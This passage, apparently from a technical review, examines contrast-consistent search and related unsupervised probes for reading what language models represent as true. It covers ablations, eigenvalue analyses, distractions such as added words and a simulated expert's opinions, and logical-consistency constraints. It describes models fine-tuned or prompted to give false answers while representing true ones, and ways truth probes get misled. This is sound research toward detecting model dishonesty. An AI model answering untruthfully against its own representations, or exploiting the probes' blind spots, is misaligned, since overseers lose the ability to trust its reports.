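It was surprising that an unsupervised method beat the models' own answers, but the average gain depends heavily on T5. Without T5, it falls from 4 points to less than 2. CCS also does much worse than the labelled probe. For GPT-J, the labelled probe shows that a linear function could answer 78% of the questions correctly, but the direction CCS found answered 62%.

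Other results suggest that the directions CCS finds generalize across datasets. Burns and colleagues trained probes on Amazon product reviews and tested them on the other datasets, where they averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. CCS also did more than recover the model's answer from the activations. In one experiment, the researchers put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt and recorded the activation at the end, where DeBERTa's output should carry little information about the sentiment. CCS was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the outputs.

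Such a method is useful mainly because a model may give false answers while representing the true ones. Burns and colleagues tried to create this situation by placing absurd questions and answers before each real question, including one that put the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the other models hardly reacted to the absurd text and the result comes mainly from one model. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, not because it was imitating falsehoods. CCS also kept its accuracy only on the encoder's activations. On the decoder's activations, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues note that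 they did not test a model that was actively lying.

The researchers also used labels to balance each dataset, so that each of the two answers was right equally often. Without this balance, subtracting the averages can remove truth along with the answer word. In the earlier example, suppose that the right answer is yes for 99 questions out of 100. The "Yes" texts score 6 ninety-nine times and 4 once, so their average is 5.98, and subtracting it leaves a truth signal of only 0.02 in each of the 99 true texts. If the right answer is always yes, the average is 6 and no truth signal is left.

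Without labels, no one can check whether a dataset is balanced, and some of the most interesting datasets will be far from balanced. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for malicious code when nearly all the available code is harmless. They trained probes on solutions to school mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B, and varied the share of correct solutions. CCS did significantly worse when every solution was correct than with balanced data, but at least as well when every solution was wrong, although the argument implies that it should fail in both cases. In a second test, on sequences of computer commands, they trained on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. No method that learned from those sets scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands over malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

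### Does the method need its loss function?

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. For each pair, they computed the difference ã(x⁺) − ã(x⁻), then used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction is called the first principal component. If truth is the main thing that still distinguishes the two texts of a pair, the differences will point one way when the answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no, so the direction of greatest variation will be the truth direction.

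PCA reached an average accuracy of 70.1%, which was 98% of CCS's accuracy. In Fry and colleagues' experiments, PCA reached 73% and CCS 71%. They concluded that CCS works because of the contrast pairs and that its specific loss function is not essential.

This does not make negation irrelevant. The researcher has already used it to build the pairs, and PCA contains a version of the consistency rule. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, showed this with a textbook identity. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two texts along some direction. Then

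Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻).

PCA makes the left side as large as possible, which requires scores that vary a lot and a negative covariance between the scores of a statement and its denial. The first requirement resembles the confidence loss. The second is a loose form of negation consistency, since a statement tends to score high when its denial scores low.

Fry and colleagues wrote a loss that makes the balance between these two aims adjustable. For a direction of length one, let D be the average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² and M the average of (s⁺ + s⁻)². Their midpoint-displacement loss is

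L = λM − (1 − λ)D,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. A small M means that the two scores are nearly opposite, and a large D means that they are far apart. At λ = 0 only the distance counts, which is PCA on the differences again. When the researchers set λ to imitate CCS, accuracy was 72%. When they set it for the best accuracy, it rose to 76%, but they needed labels to find that value.

They also compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from separate runs of CCS had an average similarity of 0.78. The midpoint-displacement probes tuned for accuracy had a similarity of only 0.38 to CCS, and the PCA probes 0.17, although all of these methods had roughly the same accuracy. Good accuracy is therefore not enough to identify one direction as the model's representation of truth.

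EleutherAI tried adjusting the weights too, in a follow-up project that it describes as largely unsuccessful. The team used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder ones in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, the negation term made the probes worse and the variance term made them better. The best settings used variance without negation and scored 0.648, on the same scale where 0.5 is guessing, while equal weights for the two gave 0.611. Those differences are small, and the activations used for training came from a position in the text that the models' fine-tuning had not covered, but the results are still awkward for a method whose appeal lies in the negation rule.

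### Removing one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, took CCS apart more directly. They trained probes on activations from the middle of Llama-2-7B with the full loss, with the confidence loss alone and with the consistency loss alone, using 30 random starts for each. They chose five datasets on which CCS works well. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

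| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the negation rule from the loss cost at most 6 points, and removing the confidence loss cost at least 26.

The confidence loss is meant to prevent a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. If it did only that, other ways of preventing the same failure should work equally well. Schouten and Bloem tried two, fixing the length of w so that the probe could not shrink its weights to zero, and removing the directions along which the training activations do not vary. Even with both changes, the consistency loss alone reached only 58% to 74%.

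Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions of high variance. To produce readings near 0 or 1, the score w · ã(x) must be far from zero. If w has a fixed length, that is possible only along directions in which the activations spread widely. They checked this on the film reviews. Probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 to the first principal component of the activations. Probes trained with the consistency loss alone lay almost entirely outside the space of the leading components.

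Activations have thousands of dimensions and vary very little along many of them. If both texts of a pair score close to zero along such a direction, both readings are close to 0.5 and sum to about one. The consistency loss is then close to its minimum for a reason unrelated to negation. High-variance directions avoid this problem. They also tend to be the right ones, because the researcher has built pairs that differ in only one property, and that property often accounts for much of the variation.

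At the full stop after the answer, however, the first principal component of the differences was nearly useless for three datasets, with accuracies of 56% for comparisons, 51% for cities and 53% for Amazon reviews. CCS reached 92% or more on all three. Later components did contain the information, with the second giving 97% for cities and 92% for Amazon reviews, and the fourth giving 94% for comparisons. The negation rule does seem to help here, because CCS found a good direction that choosing the direction of greatest variance did not.

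### Consistency relative to size

Schouten and Bloem conclude that CCS should look for consistency relative to the size of the scores. Suppose a pair scores 10 and −9 along one direction, and 0.1 and 0.1 along another. The sums are 1 and 0.2, so the second direction seems more consistent, although it gives both texts exactly the same score. If we divide the square of the sum by the sum of the squares, we get

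1² / (10² + 9²) ≈ 0.006 for the first direction, and

0.2² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 2 for the second.

This ratio is 0 when the two scores are exact opposites and 2 when they are equal, so it correctly favours the first direction.

We can then look for the direction w with the lowest ratio over the whole dataset. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be tables with one row for each pair, holding the centred activations ã(x⁺) and ã(x⁻). Let C = X⁺ + X⁻ be their sum, and let X be the two tables stacked on top of each other. The task is to minimise

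(wᵀCᵀCw) / (wᵀXᵀXw).

The numerator adds up the squared sums and the denominator adds up the squared scores. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, for which standard software finds the exact solution in one calculation. A second version subtracts the denominator from the numerator instead of dividing by it, with w fixed at length one:

wᵀ(CᵀC − XᵀX)w = 2 Σ s⁺s⁻.

The right-hand side is twice the sum, over all pairs, of the product of the two scores. A product is strongly negative when the two scores are large and have opposite signs, so the method picks the direction with the most negative total. In the example, the products are −90 and 0.01. Reversing w changes the sign of both scores but leaves each product unchanged, so the new method has the same difficulty as CCS in telling true from false.

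Both versions matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS is reliable. Where CCS is unreliable, their accuracy fell between its best and worst runs. On one dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the random start, while the subtraction version scored 82% every time and the ratio version 73%. EleutherAI had earlier solved its own variant as an eigenvalue problem to improve accuracy, whereas Schouten and Bloem were more interested in what else the solution contains.

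### What the eigenvalues reveal

An eigenvalue problem yields a list of directions, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the texts of a pair oppose each other along it. If the pairs differ in only one property, one eigenvalue should stand out, as it does for the Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were consistently closer together for the datasets on which CCS gave erratic results. Researchers can therefore check the eigenvalues, without any labels, for signs that several directions fit the negation rule about equally well, in which case CCS may find a different one each time it runs.

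One such dataset is COPA, in which the model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. All the methods did little better than guessing. Two eigenvalues stood out, so Schouten and Bloem examined the pairs with the most extreme scores on the first eigenvector. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the option in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the option in which they were gracious scored −2.3. Across such examples, unpleasant outcomes scored high and pleasant ones low. The two options in a COPA question often differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, and the first eigenvector tracked pleasantness. The second eigenvector chose the plausible option 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs (68%).

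The model had a truth-related direction, but the search ranked it second. Without labels, the eigenvalues could show that there were two candidates, but not which one to use. Even if a single eigenvalue had dominated, the property separating the pairs might not have been truth.

Schouten and Bloem also deliberately put several contrasts into one dataset. They wrote four versions of each sentence about a city, which named either the right or the wrong country, with or without a negation. The first eigenvector separated true sentences from false ones. The second separated them by whether the sentence would be true with any negation removed, and the third by whether it contained a negation. They could tell the three apart because they knew which country each city was in.

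## What besides truth passes the negation test?

Any yes-or-no property of the questions can pass the negation test, even whether a question begins with the letter A. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved this for contrast-consistent search and showed in experiments that the method sometimes finds such properties instead of truth.

### A perfect loss for any property

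Take any property h that gives each question q the value 1 or 0. Suppose h is 1 for questions that begin with "A" and 0 for all others. Now define a probe with the readings

r(x⁺) = h(q) and r(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

"Are cats mammals?" begins with "A", so the probe gives 1 to the text that ends in "Yes" and 0 to the text that ends in "No". "Is Paris in Spain?" gets 0 and 1. The two readings always sum to one, so the consistency loss is [h + (1 − h) − 1]² = 0. One of the two readings is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero as well. No probe can have a lower loss than this, not even a perfect truth probe. The probe's answer to each question is

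p = ½ [h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h,

so it answers yes to exactly those questions that begin with "A". (The readings of a real probe never quite reach 0 or 1, so its loss could only get close to zero, but that is equally true of a truth probe.)

The probe in the proof combines the first letter of a text with its last word. It gives 1 to texts that begin with "A" and end in "Yes", and to texts that begin with another letter and end in "No". Truth combines two features in the same way, because a text is true if its last word matches the right answer. A probe that detected only the first letter would fail the test. Both texts of a pair begin with the same letter, so it would output 1 for both or 0 for both, and its consistency loss would be 1.

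### Changing a probe's answers without changing its loss

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that from any probe, even an imperfect one, we can construct another with exactly the same loss whose answers match any property we choose.

The proof uses the symmetrised confidence loss, because the original favours low readings. Under the original, a probe that gave 0.4 to every text would have a total loss of 0.20, and one that gave 0.6 a loss of 0.40. The symmetrised version is

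[min(r(x⁺), r(x⁻), 1 − r(x⁺), 1 − r(x⁻))]²,

which gives both of those probes a loss of 0.20. (*OpenHalDet*, from 2026, still uses the original.)

Suppose a probe gives a pair the readings 0.9 and 0.2, so that it answers yes, and we want it to answer no. We replace each reading r with 1 − r:

| Readings | Consistency loss | Symmetrised confidence loss | Total | p | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
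| 0.9, 0.2 | (1.1 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 | yes |
| 0.1, 0.8 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 | no |

This works for any pair of readings. The new sum differs from one by

(1 − r(x⁺)) + (1 − r(x⁻)) − 1 = −(r(x⁺) + r(x⁻) − 1),

which has the same square as before. The symmetrised confidence loss depends on the smallest of four numbers, and the replacement only changes their order. Meanwhile p becomes 1 − p, which reverses the answer unless p was exactly 0.5. We make this replacement for every question on which the probe disagrees with the property we have chosen, and leave the other questions alone. The new probe agrees with the property everywhere, and its loss has not changed.

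The same symmetry turned any of the 1,024 readings of ten pairs that pass the negation test into any other. The theorem also shows that requiring confidence does not break this symmetry.

### When can a linear probe do this?

Both proofs choose the readings separately for each question. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the proofs do not show that a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation can produce those readings, or that training would find the right weights. The probe that CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no strong argument that these favour truth.

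With few enough training pairs, a linear probe can produce almost any set of answers. Suppose we have n pairs and want the answer yes for k of them and no for the rest. We can give each "Yes" text a score of c/k where we want yes and −c/(n − k) where we want no, and give each "No" text the opposite of its partner's score. As c grows, the readings approach 0 and 1 and the loss approaches zero. Because the researcher has subtracted each side's average, the scores of the "Yes" texts must add up to zero, and so must those of the "No" texts. The scores above meet both restrictions, which rule out only "yes to everything" and "no to everything". Since there are 2n texts and two restrictions, activations with at least 2n − 2 numbers are enough to produce these scores, provided the activations have no special alignment.

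In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023), the activation vectors had 1,024 numbers for UnifiedQA and 4,096 for GPT-J. By this calculation, a linear probe could fit coin flips almost perfectly on up to 513 pairs with UnifiedQA and 2,049 with GPT-J, so a low loss on that few training pairs is no evidence that the probe has found anything. The loss of a probe fitted to coin flips should rise on new pairs, because the coin flips it was fitted to give no information about new ones.

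Roger found that the loss on held-out questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving every text a score of 0.4. The probes often rated both texts of a new pair as true, or both as false. They still answered most questions correctly because they usually gave the right text a higher score than the wrong one. Removing the mild penalty on large weights made the held-out loss much higher.

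Collin Burns replied under Roger's post that he cares mainly about accuracy, and that researchers can always include the questions they want answered in the training data. That may be a good way to get answers, but we learn very little from a probe's consistency on questions it was trained on.

Testing a probe on held-out pairs can reveal whether it has fitted coincidences in the training pairs. A probe that has found a real but irrelevant property will still pass, because the new pairs will have that property too.

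### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding an irrelevant property. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of texts that contained the same film review, with one text calling the review positive and the other calling it negative. Both texts in a pair ended with the same added word, which was "Banana" for a random half of the pairs and "Shed" for the rest. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights and reported the results of all 50, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

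Without the extra words, CCS, PCA and k-means (a standard method that sorts points into groups) all classified the reviews well. With the extra words, the accuracy of all three fell to 50%. PCA and k-means now separated reviews with "Banana" from reviews with "Shed", and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the model's activations did contain the sentiment.

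It may seem odd that a word shared by both texts can satisfy the negation rule. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by supposing that the model represents the combination of two features along a direction of its own, something that earlier work had observed. Suppose the scores along such a direction are:

| Final word | "positive" text | "negative" text |
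|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | 1 |

Each pair has opposite scores, as the negation rule requires. In both the "positive" and "negative" groups, half of the texts score 1 and half score −1, so each group's average is zero. Subtracting the averages therefore does not change the scores along this direction.

The distraction did not always work. When Chinchilla had to choose the topic of a text, the right answer stayed more prominent than the extra word, and PCA and k-means found it. The CCS runs were split, with some finding the answer and others the extra word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also more resistant to the distraction. These results fit the researchers' explanation that the methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations, which may not be truth.

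### Alice's opinion

Text in real datasets rarely ends in a word like "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees. After each review, it stated at random that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and then ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the sentiment of the review itself, and this time the CCS runs did not split into two groups. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and in T5, an older model, but in T5-FLAN-XXL it took about five.

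The researchers warn in a footnote that the probes may only detect whether two words match, rather than the model's representation of what Alice believes. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the words match in the "positive" text and differ in the "negative" one. If she thinks it is negative, the reverse is true. A probe that outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch would therefore reproduce her opinion every time, even if the model had no representation of Alice.

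Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The model had to choose which of two topics fit a text. The prompt contained three worked examples, in which Alice gave wrong answers whenever the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers chose each probe's sign using only the other half, to test whether the probe went wrong on companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

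Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result with smaller models. None of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla, tracked Alice's opinion of companies, and PCA classified every company text correctly. The model's own answers did follow her opinion, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. Label-free probes are meant for cases like this, where the activations hold the right answer but the output is wrong. Laurito and colleagues think the difference in model size most likely explains the conflicting results, since Alice's opinion was not prominent in the smaller model's activations. If so, this failure may be more common with larger models.

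### The wording of the prompt

The researchers deliberately added the distraction in these experiments. They also tried changing only the instructions, using a set of questions about common misconceptions. In one version they told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths, and in another they attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. Both versions gave better results on Chinchilla than a plain prompt, but the effect on other models was less systematic.

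Laurito and colleagues found that this dataset contained many ambiguous questions and gave results too noisy to interpret. They repeated the experiment with a different set of true and false claims on Mistral-7B, with these accuracies in percent:

| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Probe with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Laurito and colleagues interpret the differences as changes in the knowledge itself, since a prompt can lead a model to simulate a better-informed speaker. But the labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the right answers were apparently about as easy to read each time. A simpler explanation is that the instructions made those answers more prominent.

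Roger saw a similar pattern in the last layer of GPT-J. Adding "That's right!" to the end of every text made CCS much worse but didn't hurt a probe trained with labels. CCS did better eight layers earlier, perhaps because the last layer mostly holds what the model needs to predict the next word.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts in every case the researchers looked at. They take this as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect. This is fairly weak evidence, because some questions are harder than others for any probe, which would make the errors overlap anyway. PCA on the differences between contrast pairs also rewards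 a loose form of negation consistency.

### Removing the distractions

Laurito, Hänni and colleagues developed a remedy called cluster normalisation. They first average the two activations of each pair, which cancels whatever is opposite in the two texts, such as the answer word, and keeps whatever they share, such as "Banana". A clustering program groups similar averages. They then subtract the averages of the "positive" and "negative" texts within each group instead of over the whole dataset.

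In the example above, the program would ideally put the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another. Within the "Banana" group, every "positive" text scores 1 along the distracting direction, so the group's average is also 1 and subtracting it leaves zero. The same happens in the "Shed" group, where the average is −1. The difference between true and false texts remains, because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

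On Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy considerably in three of four comparisons (figures in percent):

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The researchers used clusters only in training and tested the probes with ordinary centring, because a useful probe should also work on texts that belong to none of the training clusters. Results on five other models were broadly similar, although the method worsened the results for Phi-2 when the distraction was Alice's opinion. The method made almost no difference in the experiment with Professor Smith.

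Cluster normalisation can also remove truth. If every review in a group is positive, the truth signal is the same throughout the group, and subtracting the average erases it. The program allowed groups as small as five pairs, and five random pairs from a balanced dataset all have the same right answer one time in 16. A bigger danger is that the program might group the pairs by sentiment, since both texts of a pair contain the same review. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method only works if the pair averages contain no information about the right answer. They think this holds in practice but needs more study.

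*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained CCS with its original settings and reported accuracy for the best layer and the better sign. CCS scored 67% on school mathematics, 63% on questions about misconceptions and 53% on comparisons of answers to users' requests, while the paper's own label-free method scored 77%, 91% and 68%. The original CCS therefore left a lot of room for improvement on these tasks, but the figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from distractions that cluster normalisation could have removed.

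### Other people's beliefs

Even without distractions, some properties closely resemble truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that coherence cannot distinguish truth from properties such as "true and commonly believed". For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

The equation is correct, but it compares a claim about x with the opposite claim about x. CCS compares the readings for x and for its negation, which is a different test. Suppose most people believe, wrongly, that bats are blind:

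| Property | "Bats are blind" | "Bats are not blind" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Believed by most people | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True and believed by most people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that applied "true and believed by most people" to both a statement and its negation would pass the check only where the popular view is correct. "Believed by most people", which Levinstein and Herrmann also mention, passes whenever most people hold a view either way, so their objection holds for that property. On a set of questions where the popular answer is always wrong, this property is exactly the opposite of truth. A researcher who used the truth labels for those questions to choose the probe's sign would then find the probe perfectly accurate on them.

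Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, using simple sentences and their negations as contrast pairs. The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so it was mainly detecting negation, even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average. This result depends on the probes' extra layer of 100 units, which made them non-linear. A linear probe could hardly separate the groups this well, because centring gives both the same average score along every direction. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested for reliance on the negation word by replacing it with a meaningless marker, which lowered the scores of some models but not of others.

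Farquhar and colleagues consider a more general version of the problem, in which the probe reads the beliefs of someone the model is simulating. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. A person who believes a statement usually disbelieves its negation, so a feature that tracks this person's beliefs will obey the negation rule. It will also obey any other rule of logic, as long as the person is consistent. They therefore expect the problem to persist in methods that use more rules. Their experiment with Alice's stated opinion is not clear evidence for this, because word matching could also explain the result.

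There is also evidence that a probe can find something other than the opinions a model is currently expressing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports experiments on models trained to answer untruthfully in some contexts. Probes fitted to the middle layers in truthful contexts, with or without labels, also worked well in the untruthful ones. The models therefore still represented the right answer when they gave a different one. However, this could be a representation of what a simulated person believes, if that person happened to be right about these questions.

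### Can we list the candidates and sort them?

In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, Burns (2022) accepted that CCS might find the wrong truth-like feature, but argued that a model would have few such features. A model might regularly represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would believe it. It would gain little by representing whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt asked about him. Researchers could therefore list all the candidates by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Burns expected one to three bits of information to then be enough to identify the model's own beliefs, and thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

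Roger searched UnifiedQA and GPT-J for CCS probes over 20 rounds, requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the rounds. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Roger also found that combinations of these probes are often good probes too. If each of the 20 is either included or left out, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

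Burns answered that perpendicular probes may still give the same answers. Suppose all true texts lie at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all false texts at (−1, −1, …, −1). The coordinates are perpendicular, but each one separates true from false perfectly, so they agree on every text. The probes' accuracies support Burns. Whenever two probes disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a probe with 92% accuracy and one with 91% can disagree on at most 17% of the questions. Roger's probes are therefore not 20 very different features on these datasets, though they might still differ on questions where the popular view is wrong or where nobody knows the answer.

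Roger also found that removing a single direction, the one joining the average true text to the average false text, reduced both CCS and labelled probes to chance accuracy. Burns found this encouraging and saw it as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. But one reader of the post produced the same effect with artificial data that had two independent informative dimensions, so the result may be more a fact about geometry than about language models.

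Burns suggested sorting the candidates without labels by using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A feature for "what a human would say" should be close to 50% on such questions, while a feature for the model's own beliefs should be near 0% or 100%. CCS makes this test harder because its confidence loss penalises uncertainty. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes a probe towards extreme readings even if the feature it has found is close to 50%.

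The test would also fail for a simulated believer that is not human. Burns considered a model that simulates a deceptive AI. To lie deliberately, the simulated AI would have to track when it was lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from the representations of the model's honest beliefs. Burns presented this as a rough sketch. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the whole approach because they expect models to represent many believers instead of a few.

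Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method is a small test of Burns's argument, because it lists the candidates directly. As Burns predicted, only a few stood out for the city sentences and for COPA. But truth ranked first only for the cities, and the researchers had to read the examples or know the answers to tell which candidate was which. Their pairs also came from simple datasets without rival believers, so the short lists do not show how many believers a model represents when the text prompts it to simulate them.

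## Do mutual exclusivity and other logical rules narrow the candidates?

Extra logical rules exclude many features that pass the negation test, but they cannot exclude the beliefs of a person or fictional character who never contradicts themselves. Burns and colleagues suggested adding more consistency rules to contrast-consistent search, and true statements satisfy many rules besides negation. For example, a city cannot be in two countries, and "A and B" cannot be true if A is false.

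### Turning the rules into penalties

Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "Lyon is in France", 0.3 to "Lyon is in Spain" and 0.1 to "Lyon is in Italy". It also gives 0.2 to "Lyon is in France and Lyon is in Spain", 0.9 to the same sentence with "or", and 0.7 to "Lyon is in Europe". Call the simple statements F, S, I and E. If the readings are probabilities, they must satisfy these rules:

| Rule | Constraint | Readings | Penalty |
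|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusivity | r(F) + r(S) + r(I) ≤ 1 | 1.2 > 1 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Conjunction | r(F and S) ≤ the smaller of r(F) and r(S) | 0.2 ≤ 0.3 | 0 |
| Disjunction | r(F or S) = r(F) + r(S) − r(F and S) | 0.9 = 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.2 | 0 |
| Entailment | r(F) ≤ r(E) | 0.8 > 0.7 | 0.1² = 0.01 |

If we know Lyon is in one of the three countries, the first three readings must sum to exactly one. As with negation, a researcher can use the penalties to test a finished probe or to train a new one. Tests that turn probabilities into bets rely on the same constraints.

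The reading for a conjunction also has a lower limit, r(F and S) ≥ r(F) + r(S) − 1, which is 0.1 here. But Lyon cannot be in both countries, so the conjunction should get 0. At least one of the readings 0.8 and 0.3 is therefore too high.

Richardson and colleagues use a more general recipe that works for any logical rule. It treats the statements as independent, adds up the probabilities of all the true/false assignments that satisfy the rule, and takes the negative logarithm. For "exactly one country", the sum is

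0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.572,

so the penalty is −ln 0.572, or about 0.56. This recipe punishes uncertainty. A probe that gives each country ⅓ satisfies the sum rule perfectly, but its penalty is 0.81. Training on it would push a probe towards extreme readings, as the confidence loss does.

### Which features do the extra rules exclude?

Pairing each of ten cities with the same three countries gives 30 statements. Negation consistency leaves 2³⁰ readings, or about 1.07 billion. If each city is in exactly one of the countries, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 readings remain, about one in 18,000.

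Rules about "and", "or" and entailment remove none of those 59,049. Once a reading has put each city in a country, there is always a way to assign values to the compound sentences that obeys the rules. These rules can only reject a probe that reads the compound sentences wrongly. Here is how several features do:

| What the probe detects | Negation | Exactly one country | And, or, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
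| The absence of "not" | passes | fails | passes |
| A random added word, reversed by "not" | passes | usually fails | usually fails |
| The word "France", reversed by "not" | passes | passes | fails |
| Whether most people believe the sentence | passes | can fail | can fail |
| The share of people who believe it | passes | passes | passes |
| One consistent person's beliefs | passes | passes | passes |

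A probe that detects the absence of "not" places Lyon in all three countries, which violates mutual exclusivity. Suppose "Banana" or "Shed" is added at random to each contrast pair. The chance that exactly one of a city's three statements gets "Banana" is 3/8, so a "Banana" probe has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of satisfying exclusivity for all ten cities. A probe for the word "France" satisfies exclusivity because it places every city in France. But it also accepts "Lyon is in France and Lyon is in Spain" while rejecting "Lyon is in Spain", which breaks the rule that a conjunction is true only if both parts are true.

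Logical rules can exclude some probes for popular belief but not others. Suppose 40% of people think Lyon is in France, 35% Spain and 25% Italy. No country has a majority, but 75% believe "Lyon is in France or Lyon is in Spain", so a probe for what most people believe breaks the disjunction rule. A probe that gives the percentages themselves, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, breaks no rule, because averaging the beliefs of consistent people always yields consistent probabilities.

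As Farquhar and colleagues expected, any consistent person's beliefs pass every test, even if they are wrong. Someone who thinks Lyon is in Italy will reject "Lyon is in France or Lyon is in Spain" and accept "Lyon is in Europe". Each of the 59,049 readings is a possible set of beliefs about the ten cities, and logic alone cannot identify the correct one. A character such as Alice, whose stated opinions misled the probes in the film-review experiments, could therefore satisfy every rule in the table.

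### Which side means "true"?

Burns and colleagues propose that conjunctions can also show, without labels, which end of a probe's scale means "true". Suppose the probe puts "Lyon is in France" and "Tokyo is in Brazil" in different groups. If it has sorted them correctly, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence. The group where the probe puts the joined sentence is the false group.

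This requires a model that understands "and" and a probe that also works on compound sentences. The probe doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose half the statements are true, and the probe classifies 71% of both simple and compound sentences correctly, with independent errors. Then a single "and" sentence gives the right sign about 62% of the time, and a majority vote over 100 of them gives it more than 99% of the time.

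Swapping true and false throughout makes "and" behave like "or" and vice versa, so the method works only because the researcher knows which word is which. A probe that put all long sentences in one group could give a consistent but meaningless answer, so the researcher should check that the "or" sentences end up in the opposite group.

The method also can't distinguish truth from consistent error. A person who believes that Tokyo is in Brazil and that Lyon is not in France also rejects the "and" sentence and accepts the "or" sentence. If a probe read this person's beliefs, the conjunctions would correctly identify which group the person believes, but the probe would still be wrong about both cities.

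### Do truth probes follow "and" and "or"?

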